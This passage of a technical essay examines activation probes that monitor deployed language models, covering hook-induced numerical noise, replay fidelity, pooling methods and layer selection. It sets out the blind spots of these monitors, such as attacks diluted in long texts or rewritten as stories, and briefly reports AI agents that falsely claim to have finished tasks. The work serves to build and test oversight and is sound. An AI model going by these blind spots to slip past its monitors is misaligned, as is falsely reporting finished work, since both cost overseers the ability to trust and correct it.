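Ke and colleagues offer a likely explanation for the queries and keys. They inspected vLLM's code for Qwen models and found that the compiler fuses the normalisation of queries and keys with the next step, which rotates each vector by an angle that depends on its token position. The fused kernel writes only the rotated vectors to memory, in bf16, so a hook before the rotation would add a rounding, while copying the rotated vectors might avoid it. At 32 bits, values in memory are as precise as those in the kernel, so storing the vector loses no precision.

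They also found fusion inside the MLP and at the point where a layer adds its result to the residual stream. There, the fused kernel applies RMSNorm to the 32-bit sum and separately stores a bf16 copy of the sum for later layers. A hook that reads the stored copy should change nothing unless it makes the compiler split the kernel, in which case RMSNorm will receive the rounded sum instead. Many probes read the residual stream, so an operator should test this point in bf16 on their own model and software version.

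To record attention weights, an operator has to switch to slower attention code. This code also adds numbers in a different order, so the recorded weights come from a slightly different computation than the one that normally serves users.

### Why two unobserved runs can differ

The kernels in a typical forward pass add numbers in a fixed order, so running the same batch again on a GPU produces the same result. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines reports that multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same bits each time. The company disputes a common explanation for varying outputs, also given by Yuan and colleagues, that thousands of GPU threads run at once and may finish in a different order each run, which would change the order of additions.

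But the fixed order depends on the size of the batch. When there are many rows, the GPU can give each row to one core, which adds up the whole row. With only a few rows, many cores would be idle, so the software may split each row among several cores and combine their partial sums. A kernel is batch-invariant if a request gets the same bits whatever the batch size, and most kernels for matrix multiplication aren't. On a live server, the batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests, which a user can't control or predict.

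Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, generating 1,000 tokens per answer with greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token. The model produced 80 different texts, all of which matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 answers said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

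In this experiment, the noise floor depends heavily on how much of each answer is compared. The most common text appeared only 78 times, so two randomly chosen answers would differ at least 92% of the time, but never in the first 102 tokens. Even a monitor that changed every answer would be hard to detect by comparing the full texts.

Benchmark accuracy can also vary a lot. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, using two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes long chains of reasoning, accuracy on the AIME'24 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in bf16 and zero at 32 bits. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each one counts for more than three points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points in bf16 and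 0.12 at 32 bits.

Benchmark accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether a monitor interferes. Two runs from configurations that vary this much will typically differ by about 13 points on AIME'24 ($9.15 \times \sqrt{2}$), so a ten-point drop after installing a monitor could come entirely from a change of batch size or hardware.

#### How a slower server changes the batches

A monitor can also change the outputs without adding any rounding, by slowing the server so that each request takes longer and overlaps with more of the others. The average number of requests in progress equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each request takes. Suppose 16 requests arrive per second and each needs 500 tokens. At 7.0 milliseconds per token, a request takes 3.5 seconds, so 56 are in progress on average. If the time per token rises to 7.3 milliseconds, as Yu and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B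 with DMI-Lib, the average rises to about 58.

Larger batches can change the order of additions, which can occasionally change a token. The monitor can have the same effect by using GPU memory and so lowering the maximum batch size. This is an inference from Thinking Machines' account of batch size and Yu and colleagues' measurements of latency, and neither group tested it directly. If it is right, a hook that passes every test with fixed batches may still affect what users see on a busy server.

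Batch-invariant kernels would prevent this, but they make the server slower. In Thinking Machines' test with Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with standard vLLM, 55 seconds with a first version of the batch-invariant kernels and 42 seconds with better attention code. Thinking Machines had not put much work into optimising the kernels, so the slowdown could shrink. Yuan and colleagues suggest storing the weights at 16 bits and calculating at 32, which makes rounding differences much smaller but doesn't guarantee that they disappear.

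### A test procedure

With fixed batches, the noise floor should be zero, so an operator can attribute any changed bit to the monitor. Under live load the floor is higher, and the operator has to compare rates of change. A thorough test includes both:

1. Fix the model weights, the type and number of GPUs, the software version, the prompts and the batches. Use greedy decoding.
2. Run the prompts twice without the monitor and compare the logits, which are the model's scores for every possible next token. If any bits differ, look for the cause before continuing.
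3. Run the same prompts with the monitor. Count the prompts whose logits changed, and note the largest change and the first token at which the texts differ.
4. If anything changed, switch on the hooks one site at a time, and repeat the test at 32 bits. A change that disappears at 32 bits is probably a rounding effect. One that remains may be a bug, such as a hook that overwrites the activation.
5. Send realistic traffic to the server several times with the monitor and several times without it. Compare the differences in outputs and latency with the variation among the unobserved runs.
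6. Increase the batch size until the GPU runs out of memory, once with the monitor and once without.

The second step is necessary because the noise floor should be zero but may not be. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (2023), studied convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, on 75 platforms. The same model and input produced different results on different platforms, and sometimes in different runs on the same platform.

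Project Navi, a small monitoring project, provides a good example of the fixed-batch part in its *Gate 0* test. The test first compares two unmonitored runs of Mistral-7B-Instruct, then compares runs with and without the monitor. All tokens and logits matched bit for bit. But the test turned off the key-value cache, which live servers depend on, so it doesn't cover the code that would run in production.

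Project Navi also checked that the monitor had produced a record for each step and each of the 32 layers. Without this check, a broken monitor that records nothing would pass the other tests. This is a realistic failure, since Wei and colleagues once placed a probe on a code path that the model never used.

#### Choosing the baseline

The unobserved run should use the same engine settings as the observed one. Yu and colleagues publish DMI-Lib on the *DMI* project page, and the sample code there turns off a vLLM cache of compiled code. If that cache stays on in the unobserved run, the two runs differ in more than the hooks.

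Matching the settings isolates the effect of the hooks, but users experience the combined effect of the hooks and the changed settings. If a monitor requires slower attention code, for example, an operator should also compare the monitored server with the normal production server. DMI-Lib also has a "null mode" that copies the activations to main memory and then discards them, so an operator can measure the overhead of copying separately from the overhead of storage.

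#### Logits and the first differing token

Logits are a more sensitive measure than text because they can change without changing the chosen token. But once the texts differ, the two runs are processing different inputs, so their logits are no longer comparable. To compare logits beyond that point, the operator can feed both runs the same recorded tokens.

The first token that differs between two runs is usually one where two candidates had similar scores. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one bf16 run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

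An analyst can't tell from this token's position where in the network the numbers began to diverge, and has to compare the activations layer by layer to find out. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares TinyLlama-1.1B at different precisions on 100 mathematics prompts. At each layer, the researchers applied the model's final step to the intermediate vector to see which token was ahead. At layer 18, the leading token matched the final choice for 75.6% of the prompts on which the precisions agreed, but for only 33.9% of those on which they diverged. These choices were settled late, so a small numerical difference could still decide them.

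#### Latency and maximum batch size

For live serving, Yu and colleagues first sent 50 warm-up requests, because the first requests after a start are often unusually slow. They then sent requests at random intervals and reported the median wait for the first token and the median time per token after it. If a full buffer stalls one request in 50, these medians will hardly move, but the users who sent the stalled requests will notice, so an operator should also look at the 99th percentile. Alternating monitored and unmonitored runs also helps keep a gradual change in the machine's speed from looking like an effect of the monitor.

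The maximum batch size depends strongly on the execution mode. Yu and colleagues measured the drop from 124 to 116 requests for Qwen3-14B in compiled mode. In eager mode, DMI-Lib lowered the limit from 183 to 180. Latency rose by 3.7% in compiled mode and 3.5% in eager mode. Comparing the monitored model in eager mode with the unmonitored model in compiled mode would wrongly suggest that monitoring increased capacity by 45%, from 124 to 180 requests.

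### How much a clean result proves

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 prompts in fixed batches and finds no differences between the monitored and unmonitored runs. The true rate of differences could still be above zero. If a share $p$ of all prompts would show a difference, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

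$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an operator runs n prompts with and without monitoring and finds no differences in the answers, the rate at which monitoring changes answers is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 1,000 prompts, the limit is about 0.3%, which would still allow up to about 3,000 changed answers a day at a million requests per day. Lowering the limit to 0.01% takes about 30,000 prompts without a difference.

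The limit applies only to conditions like those in the test. The prompts should be a random sample of the relevant traffic, and their answers should be as long as real ones. In the Feynman experiment, a test that stopped after 100 tokens would have found no differences in 1,000 runs. Adding new prompts and other batch sizes is more useful than repeating the same prompts in the same batches, which would only give the same results again if the computation is deterministic.

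Live load requires a different calculation. Suppose the operator draws two independent samples of 1,000 prompts. They run the first sample twice without the monitor, and 12 outputs differ. They run the second sample once with the monitor and once without it, and 15 differ. The gap is 0.3 percentage points, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.012 \times 0.988}{1000} + \frac{0.015 \times 0.985}{1000}} \approx 0.005,$$

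or about 0.5 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.7 to 1.3 points. The monitor might have no effect, or it might double the number of differing outputs, so the test shows nothing either way.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.3 points, the operator would need about 23,000 prompts in each sample. Before the test, they should also decide how large an increase they would accept. If the limit is one percentage point, this result doesn't meet it, because the interval includes larger increases.

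Using the same prompts for both comparisons can reduce the uncertainty. Some prompts have many near-ties and tend to give different results in any pair of runs. Suppose 10 prompts differ in both comparisons, 2 only between the unobserved runs and 5 only with the monitor. The totals are again 12 and 15, but the 10 shared prompts don't affect the gap between them, so the standard error depends only on the other seven and falls to about $\sqrt{7}/1000$, or 0.26 points. A gap of 0.3 points is still inconclusive, but the operator needs far fewer prompts to settle the question.

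### Whether a replay matches the live run

A replay can't disturb the live run, since that run is already over, but we still need to check how closely the recomputed activations match the original ones.

A replay can give different numbers from the live run, even with the same weights on the same machine. The live model generated its answer one token at a time, whereas a replay usually processes the whole conversation at once. Thinking Machines give an example of attention code that works in blocks of 32 keys and handles cached keys separately from new ones. With 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones, the code needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. Without a cache, the same 128 tokens fit exactly into four blocks. The different blocks produce different partial sums, which can change the rounding.

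Using a different engine adds more differences. Ke and colleagues measured them in reinforcement learning, where developers often generate answers with vLLM and then recompute the token probabilities with Hugging Face's software before they update the model. That is a replay under another name. For $N$ generated tokens, they calculated

$$\hat D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \big[\log \mu(a_t) - \log \pi(a_t)\big]$$

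where $\mu(a_t)$ is the probability that vLLM gave to token $a_t$ and $\pi(a_t)$ is the recomputed probability. For three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, $\hat D$ was between 0.0004 and 0.0007. When differences are small, $\hat D$ is roughly half the average squared gap between the log-probabilities. The probabilities of individual tokens therefore typically differed by about 3% to 4%.

Ke and colleagues then changed the Hugging Face code to keep intermediate results at 32 bits in the three places where vLLM's compiler fuses operations. This reduced the mismatch by only 9% to 26%, so most of it must come from other differences, such as the choice of kernels and the order of additions. When they used the same implementation for both steps, with batch-invariant kernels, the mismatch was zero.

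Higher precision doesn't necessarily bring a replay closer to the live run. When Ke and colleagues kept only the MLP's intermediate results at 32 bits, the mismatch for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.00038 to 0.00042. An analyst who replays a bf16 conversation entirely at 32 bits may reduce rounding error but get a less accurate record of what the model actually computed.

A difference of this size probably doesn't matter for many purposes. It did matter in Ke and colleagues' training runs, where all four models tested under the default settings improved at first and then lost accuracy. But training feeds small errors back into the model over many updates, which doesn't happen when a probe takes a single reading.

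#### Expert routing

Some models can produce much larger differences. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many separate MLPs, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. If two experts have nearly equal router scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one processes the token. The replay then uses a different expert than the original run did, which can change the activation substantially.

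Earlier work that Ke and colleagues cite reduced this problem by recording which experts the live model chose and using the same ones in the recomputation. This also made training more stable. For a model with 40 such layers and 8 active experts per token, the record would take 320 bytes per token if each expert is identified by one byte. The residual stream of the hypothetical 40-layer model takes 0.4 MB per token, more than 1,000 times as much. Reusing the expert choices prevents the largest errors, but ordinary rounding differences remain.

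#### Measuring replay fidelity

The size of a difference doesn't reliably predict its effect. *Accuracy is not compatibility* (2026) traces a failure in Evo 2, a language model for DNA, to a numerical mismatch in a single 8-bit matrix multiplication. When the researchers added the resulting difference to the residual stream after the first block, the model's average prediction error (its loss) was 1.25. When they instead added each of five random vectors of almost exactly the same length, the loss was about 0.50 each time. The pattern of the difference therefore had to matter, though the experiment couldn't show which aspect of it was responsible.

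The same applies to a linear probe. If $h$ is the live activation and $h'$ the replayed one, the probe's score before the final squeezing function changes by

$$w \cdot (h' - h)$$

A small difference in activations along $w$ may push the score over the threshold, even though a large one at right angles to $w$ has no effect. The best test is therefore to save the live activations for a small random sample of requests, replay those requests and compare the probe's decisions on the two sets of activations. The operator should repeat this for every probe, because each has its own $w$. For a mixture-of-experts model, counting how often the replay used the same experts is also useful.

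If an investigation needs an exact replay, the operator has to log the tokens, the weights, the hardware, the software version, how the model was split across GPUs and the size of each batch. Logging the batch size adds only one integer per forward pass. The replay must also repeat the original sequence of prefill and decoding steps instead of processing the whole conversation at once.

An analyst can check a replay by comparing its final scores with a few logged from the live model. If the logged conditions are complete and the kernels are deterministic, the scores should match exactly. A mismatch would then suggest that the server used a different model or setting from the one in the log, or that something had corrupted its state. This comparison could have revealed the corrupted cache in the incident that Wei and colleagues describe.

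## Choosing which layers and token positions to read

A perfect copy of an activation is of little use if the operator can't read the relevant property from it. A 40-layer model computes 40,000 residual-stream vectors for a 1,000-token conversation, and a linear probe reads one vector at a time. The operator must therefore choose a layer, then either choose one token position or combine the scores from many positions into a single score for the text.

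### Combining the scores of many tokens

Let $h_1, \dots, h_T$ be the activations of a text with $T$ tokens, all from the same layer. A linear probe computes a score for each token, and a pooling function combines the scores:

$$s_t = w \cdot h_t, \qquad p = \sigma\big(\mathrm{pool}(s_1, \dots, s_T) + b\big)$$

The monitor raises an alarm when $p$ exceeds a threshold. Each pooling function has its own blind spot:

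| Pooling | Pooled score | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | $s_T$ | Information that hasn't reached the last position by the chosen layer |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t s_t$ | A short passage in a long text |
| Maximum | $\max_t s_t$ | Evidence spread over many tokens, none of which scores high alone |
| Maximum of rolling means | highest mean over any $k$ neighbouring tokens | Evidence scattered over places more than $k$ tokens apart |
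| Attention | $\sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot h_t)$ | Passages to which the probe gives little weight |

An attention probe learns two vectors instead of one. The vector $v$ scores each token, and the vector $q$ determines how much that token counts:

$$a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot h_j}}$$

These weights belong to the probe and are separate from the model's own attention heads. The probe can give the most weight to the wrong words. McKenzie and colleagues show a prompt in which the probe gave "jammer" a high score but put most of the weight on "research" and "purposes", so it rated the prompt as low-stakes.

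Reading only the last token has a practical advantage because it still works when the server takes the start of the prompt from its cache.

### A comparison on high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues compared pooling methods for flagging "high-stakes" conversations, in which the model's words or actions could have serious real-world consequences. Medical and investment advice are typical examples.

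GPT-4o wrote the training data. When the researchers asked it directly for examples, it overused a few words that revealed the stakes, so they had it invent situations first and then write user messages that varied in tone, length, language and style. GPT-4o also rated the stakes of each message, and its own confidence, from 1 to 10. The researchers discarded messages with stakes of 4 to 7 or confidence below 8, along with messages that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by words such as "minor" or "trivial".

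The probes were trained on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers. The tests used 6,461 examples, half of them high-stakes, from six existing datasets: chatbot conversations, tool-use requests, medical reports, doctor–patient dialogues, posts about mental health, and prompts written to provoke harmful answers.

The best probes reached an average AUROC above 0.91. Three methods did best, with only small differences between them: attention pooling, a similar method that weights tokens by their own scores, and plain averaging. Using only the last token consistently did poorly. Taking the maximum over tokens nearly matched the best methods on the doctor–patient dialogues, perhaps because single words are enough to classify them, but that dataset had only 86 test examples.

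An AUROC of 0.91 can make a probe seem more useful than it would be in operation. With the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Live traffic is probably harder, because GPT-4o also labelled the test sets and the researchers again removed the ambiguous cases. Human labels on a sample largely agreed with GPT-4o's, but a probe trained this way may still learn the particular way GPT-4o labels high stakes.

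Single words could also mislead the probe. It flagged a message from someone who had picked up a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency".

The probe's main advantage is still that it needs little compute, about 16,000 operations per token compared with 140 billion for the largest language-model monitor in the study. It is also easy to adapt. Adding 32 labelled examples from the target dataset improved the results, and with more examples the probes beat a prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

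### Why long texts are harder

No text in that study was longer than 4,000 tokens. Some current models accept a million tokens, and a pooling method that works on short texts can fail badly on long ones.

Suppose a harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, and treat tokens as independent. A monitor that takes the maximum raises a false alarm if any of the $T$ tokens crosses the threshold, which happens with probability

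$$1 - (1 - 10^{-5})^{T}.$$

The chance that at least one token in a harmless text crosses the threshold is about 1% for a text of 1,000 tokens and 63% for one of 100,000. To get back to 1% on the longer text, the operator would have to raise the threshold until only one harmless token in ten million crosses it, and would then miss weaker attacks.

Averaging has the opposite problem, because it can miss a short attack in a long text. Suppose an attack consists of 20 tokens that each score 5, while all other tokens score 0. The mean is 0.1 in a text of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 in a text of 100,000. A threshold low enough to catch the attack in the longer text would also flag any harmless text whose mean is slightly above zero.

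Attention pooling works on longer texts but has the same weakness, because its weights must sum to one. Suppose $q \cdot h_t$ is 5 for the attack tokens and 0 for the rest. Each attack token then gets $e^5 \approx 148$ times as much weight as each non-attack token. In the short text, the 20 attack tokens get 75% of the weight, and the pooled score is 3.8. In the long text, they get 3%, and the score falls to 0.14.

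The maximum of rolling means is a compromise. With a window of ten tokens, the attack scores 5 in both texts, while a single stray token with a score of 5 would raise its window's mean only to 0.5. Longer texts still contain more windows, and so more chances of a false alarm.

Real tokens aren't independent, because neighbouring tokens share context, so false alarms tend to cluster. If they came in runs of ten, the same false-alarm rate per token would produce a tenth as many separate runs, and the maximum would flag about 10% of harmless 100,000-token texts instead of 63%. A window of ten tokens wouldn't help much against such runs, because all the scores in it would be high.

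False alarms also concentrate in certain kinds of text, so a security manual might set off hundreds while a cookbook sets off none. The overall share of flagged texts is then lower than it would be if false alarms on different tokens were independent, but the same users are flagged repeatedly. The operator therefore can't calculate the false-alarm rate for texts from the rate for tokens, and has to measure it on complete harmless texts as long as those the monitor reads in use.

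### The Gemini probes

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe both failures in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because legitimate security questions, and even ordinary coding requests, can look very similar to these prompts.

The researchers read a layer halfway through the model and trained on 3,175 examples, almost all of them short. To create long test prompts, they surrounded short requests with code repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful prompts, the request came before the code, after it or just before the last repository.

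They compared several designs:

- A linear probe with mean pooling.
- A linear probe with a moving average, $E_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,E_{t-1}$, and the maximum of $E_t$ as the score for the text.
- An attention probe, which passes each activation through a small MLP first and has several heads, each with its own $q$ and $v$.
- MultiMax, which replaces each head's weighted average with the highest score of any token.
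- A rolling attention probe, which computes the weighted average within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest window.
- A probe found by AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions. It tried about 2,500 designs.

For each probe, they chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error on separate validation data. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. The table gives the error rates on the test data:

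| Classifier | False alarms, long texts | Missed attacks, short texts | Missed attacks, long texts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Linear, moving average | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 5.35% |
| Rolling attention | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.53% |
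| Attention, also trained on long texts | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 2.38% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.04% |

The results closely match the arithmetic. Probes that average over the whole text missed nearly every attack in long prompts, while probes that take a maximum caught nearly all of them but raised many false alarms. A version of MultiMax with 20 heads flagged 82% of the harmless long texts. Kramár and colleagues write at one point that the attention probe raises too many alarms on long texts, but their own error rates show the opposite. The weighted error understates some of these failures. It is only 3.53% for the attention probe, which misses seven out of eight attacks in long prompts.

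One remedy is to train on long texts. This worked well but made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations of so many million-token texts don't fit in accelerator memory. The rolling attention probe got similar results from short training texts alone. So did the AlphaEvolve probe, but the search that produced it used some long texts to score candidates, so its result is a less clean test of generalisation. The differences between the best new designs weren't statistically significant.

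The new designs seem to matter mainly when real texts are longer than the training texts. On public datasets where training and test texts came from the same source, the ordinary attention probe did as well as any other.

Attention pooling also works during live generation without storing old activations. If $A_n$ is the weighted average after $n$ tokens, the next token changes it to

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + a_{n+1}\,(v \cdot h_{n+1} - A_n)$$

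where $a_{n+1}$ is the new token's share of the total weight so far. The monitor only has to keep two numbers per head, the average and the total weight.

The rolling attention probe also missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story, while the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Of conversations that became malicious only after several turns, the probe missed 26% and Flash missed 14%. Google now uses probes based on this work in Gemini, but with miss rates this high, a determined attacker could probably get past one.

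### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade uses the probe for easy cases and a language model for harder ones. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. The system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a prompted Gemini model.

The cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash as its second stage had a lower error than either classifier alone, and it cost about one-fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt. At the best setting it sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, though an appendix gives 3%. Sending more raised the error, because the probe was right more often than Flash on prompts with extreme scores. The confidence intervals overlap for most settings, so the evidence for the cost saving is much stronger than the evidence for better accuracy.

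McKenzie and colleagues instead sent the conversations whose scores were closest to the median to a language model and averaged its score with the original one. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B reading only 40% of the conversations, this did as well as the same model reading all of them alone. Their rule suits test sets in which half the examples are high-stakes, since the median then lies near the boundary between the two classes. If only one request in 10,000 is an attack, the requests near the median are plainly harmless, and the rule would send those to the language model instead of the uncertain ones, a problem that fixed thresholds avoid.

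Neither cascade can catch an attack that the probe confidently rates as harmless. The language model labels only the requests it receives, which distorts any statistics based on those labels, as the next section explains.

### Reading before, during and after the reasoning

Pooling treats a text as a collection of tokens, but sometimes the operator wants to know what the model represents at a particular moment. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a reading can depend heavily on where in those steps it is taken.

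Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tried to predict from a model's activations whether it would call an external tool, such as a search engine, or answer without one. They had two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, work through two sets of tool-use tasks. They then trained linear probes on activations from a forward pass over the finished texts, with a separate probe for each combination of layer and position. They sampled about every fourth layer and nine positions, from just before the first reasoning token to the first token after the reasoning.

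Just before the reasoning began, the best layer's AUROC was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and task set, and above 0.90 in the fourth. It dropped markedly about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end.

An analyst who recorded only the position before the reasoning would conclude that the model had already settled on its choice, while one who recorded only the position at 5% would think the model was still undecided. The probes' predictions at the start and end of the reasoning agreed in somewhat more than 80% of cases, so the early prediction was a good but imperfect guide to the final choice.

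Either analyst could be wrong about what the model was doing. Some prompts may list no tools, and a probe could predict "no tool" from that fact without detecting any decision. Comparing the probe with a classifier trained only on the prompt's text would help rule this out.

The dip may also be weak evidence of hesitation. The position before the reasoning always comes at the same point in the format, while the position at 5% can fall on almost any word, so the activations there are more varied and probably harder to classify. Even a real early signal might not affect what the model does next, and only an intervention can test whether it does.

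### Layers and models

The best layer varies widely. On McKenzie and colleagues' training data, accuracy rose until layer 30 of 80 and then slowly declined. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) found the strongest signal for a different property at layer 22 of 32 in Mistral 7B, but less than a fifth of the way through Gemma 3 4B. Starting in the middle is sensible, but the operator still has to test other layers.

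In some models, no layer may work. Carmichael, an independent researcher, asked whether a probe can tell when a model's prediction of the next token is worse than its confidence suggests:

1. For each token, he computed the loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next.
2. He fitted a regression that predicts the loss from the model's highest probability for any token and from the length of the activation vector.
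3. He labelled each token by whether its loss was above or below this prediction, and trained a linear probe on the labels.
4. He measured the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss after removing the influence of the same two quantities.

Probes trained on shuffled labels gave correlations near zero, and he treated anything up to 0.15 as too weak to count. The clearest comparison uses Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes trained on the same text with nearly the same procedure.

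| Model | Layers | Attention heads per layer | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 32 | 0.286 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 24 | 0.091 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 0.093 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 | 0.313 |

The other four sizes of Pythia had correlations between 0.238 and 0.382. The two sizes with weak correlations, 410M and 1.4B, are the only ones with 24 layers and 16 heads. A second 1.4B model, trained on text without duplicates, had a correlation of 0.100. Searching other layers didn't help, and a small nonlinear probe raised the correlation on the test data only slightly, to 0.139 for the 410M model and 0.172 for the 1.4B model.

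The 1.4B model's signal was present early in training, with a correlation of 0.314 after 1,000 steps, about three times its final value. The 1B model also lost much of its signal partway through training but recovered it. The 1.4B model ended up better at predicting text, so an operator could not have told from its ordinary performance that this reading had become nearly useless.

This is good evidence that models differ, but the title claims more than the study can show. Only two Pythia sizes lost the signal, and they have the same number of layers and the same number of heads, so the comparison can't separate the effect of layer count from that of head count. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B also match in layers, heads and residual stream width, but the signal is strong in one and weak in the other, so training must matter as well as architecture.

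The practical effect is also smaller than the correlations suggest. When the probe and a confidence-based monitor each flagged 10% of tokens, the errors that only the probe caught made up 9.8% of all errors in Qwen 2.5 7B, which has a correlation of 0.255, and 9.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. If tokens had been flagged at random instead of by the probe, the share would have been about 8% in GPT-2, the only model for which Carmichael calculated it.

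A model that lacks one readable signal may have others. McKenzie and colleagues also tested probes for high-stakes conversations on Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in which the error signal collapsed, and reported results comparable to those on their main model. An operator who switches to a new model should therefore repeat the layer search for each property and consider that no layer may be good enough.

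### How searching for the best layer inflates its score

Searching over many layers usually makes the best-scoring layer look better than it is. Suppose that a probe on each of a model's 40 layers has a true AUROC of 0.80. With 250 positive and 250 negative test examples, each measured AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 40 scores would on average be about 0.84, or 2.2 standard errors above the true value. Searching nine token positions in each layer would raise this to about 0.86.

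Choosing among real layers inflates the score less than this, because neighbouring layers contain similar information and tend to lead to the same errors. The effect also shrinks with more test examples. But operators usually search over pooling methods, thresholds and training runs too, which gives them more chances to select a lucky result.

Kramár and colleagues' results show how large the effect can be. They trained each probe design 100 times from different random starting points. For the attention probe, the median run had a weighted test error of 3.8%, the run that did best on the validation data had 3.5%, and the run that did best on the test data had 1.8%. Reporting the test error of a run chosen on the test data would therefore have given about half the error of the run chosen on the validation data.

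The remedy is to split the data into three parts. The operator trains the probes on the first part, uses the second to choose the layer, position, pooling method and threshold, and tests only the final choice on the third. All tokens from one conversation should go into the same part, because they are so similar that splitting them would put near-copies of the training data in the third part. If the operator tries another layer after seeing the final score, the third part has become selection data, and the operator needs new data for the final test.

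When there are too few examples to split into three parts, the operator can use nested cross-validation. They set aside one fold of the data, choose the layer using only the other folds, and test the choice on the fold they set aside. They repeat this for every fold and average the results.

McKenzie and colleagues chose their layer by cross-validation on the synthetic training data, so the search couldn't inflate the results on the six test sets. Esakkiraja and colleagues highlight the best layer from their sweep, but they also report the average over all sampled layers, which selecting the best layer can't inflate. Carmichael chose each model's layer on validation data and reported most results on the same data, with newly trained probes. New probes don't remove the selection bias, because a layer that happens to suit those texts will suit them again. He also checked 12 models on separate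 test data. The correlation was lower there for nine of them, with the largest drop from 0.275 to 0.236, but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

A held-out split gives a fair estimate only for texts like those in the split. Kramár and colleagues' attention probe did well on held-out short prompts but missed most attacks in long ones, so the final test set also has to match the length and kind of text the monitor will be used on.

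## Choosing which requests to record

Unlike layers and token positions, requests are easy to sample at random, and a random sample lets the operator calculate how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth. In practice, which requests get recorded often depends on something else, such as whether a probe fired or a buffer was full. Either can be related to what the operator wants to measure.

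### Five ways to choose

Suppose that 100,000 requests reach a server in a day and that 100 of them are harmful.

**Recording everything** gives the operator all 100. This is realistic when storing one score per request, but storing raw activations works only while the link to main memory can keep up.

**Random sampling** gives each request the same chance of being recorded. A 1% sample has about 1,000 requests, of which one is harmful on average, and a 37% chance of having no harmful requests. It is good for estimating common properties, such as the typical probe score, but provides hardly any attacks to study.

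**Stratified sampling** divides requests into groups by something the operator knows beforehand, such as language or prompt length, and samples each group at its own rate. If 500 of the requests are in Finnish, a 1% random sample will contain about five. Recording 40% of the Finnish requests instead yields 200 and makes the record only about a fifth larger.

**Recording on a trigger** means saving a request when something suspicious happens, usually when a score crosses a threshold. This collects many interesting cases using little storage, but leaves out whatever the trigger misses. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports results for a small classifier that detects false successes, in which an AI agent claims to have finished a task but hasn't. When it flagged 5% of the runs, it caught 51% of the false successes. When it flagged 10%, it caught 72%, and half of its alarms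 were false. These figures imply that about 7% of all runs were false successes. If only the runs flagged at the 10% setting were recorded, false successes would make up 50% of the record, and more than a quarter of them would still be missing from it.

A trigger can also fire too late. If a probe crosses its threshold at the 300th token of an answer, the earlier activations are gone unless the system kept them in a buffer. Without a buffer, the operator can recompute them only by replaying the request.

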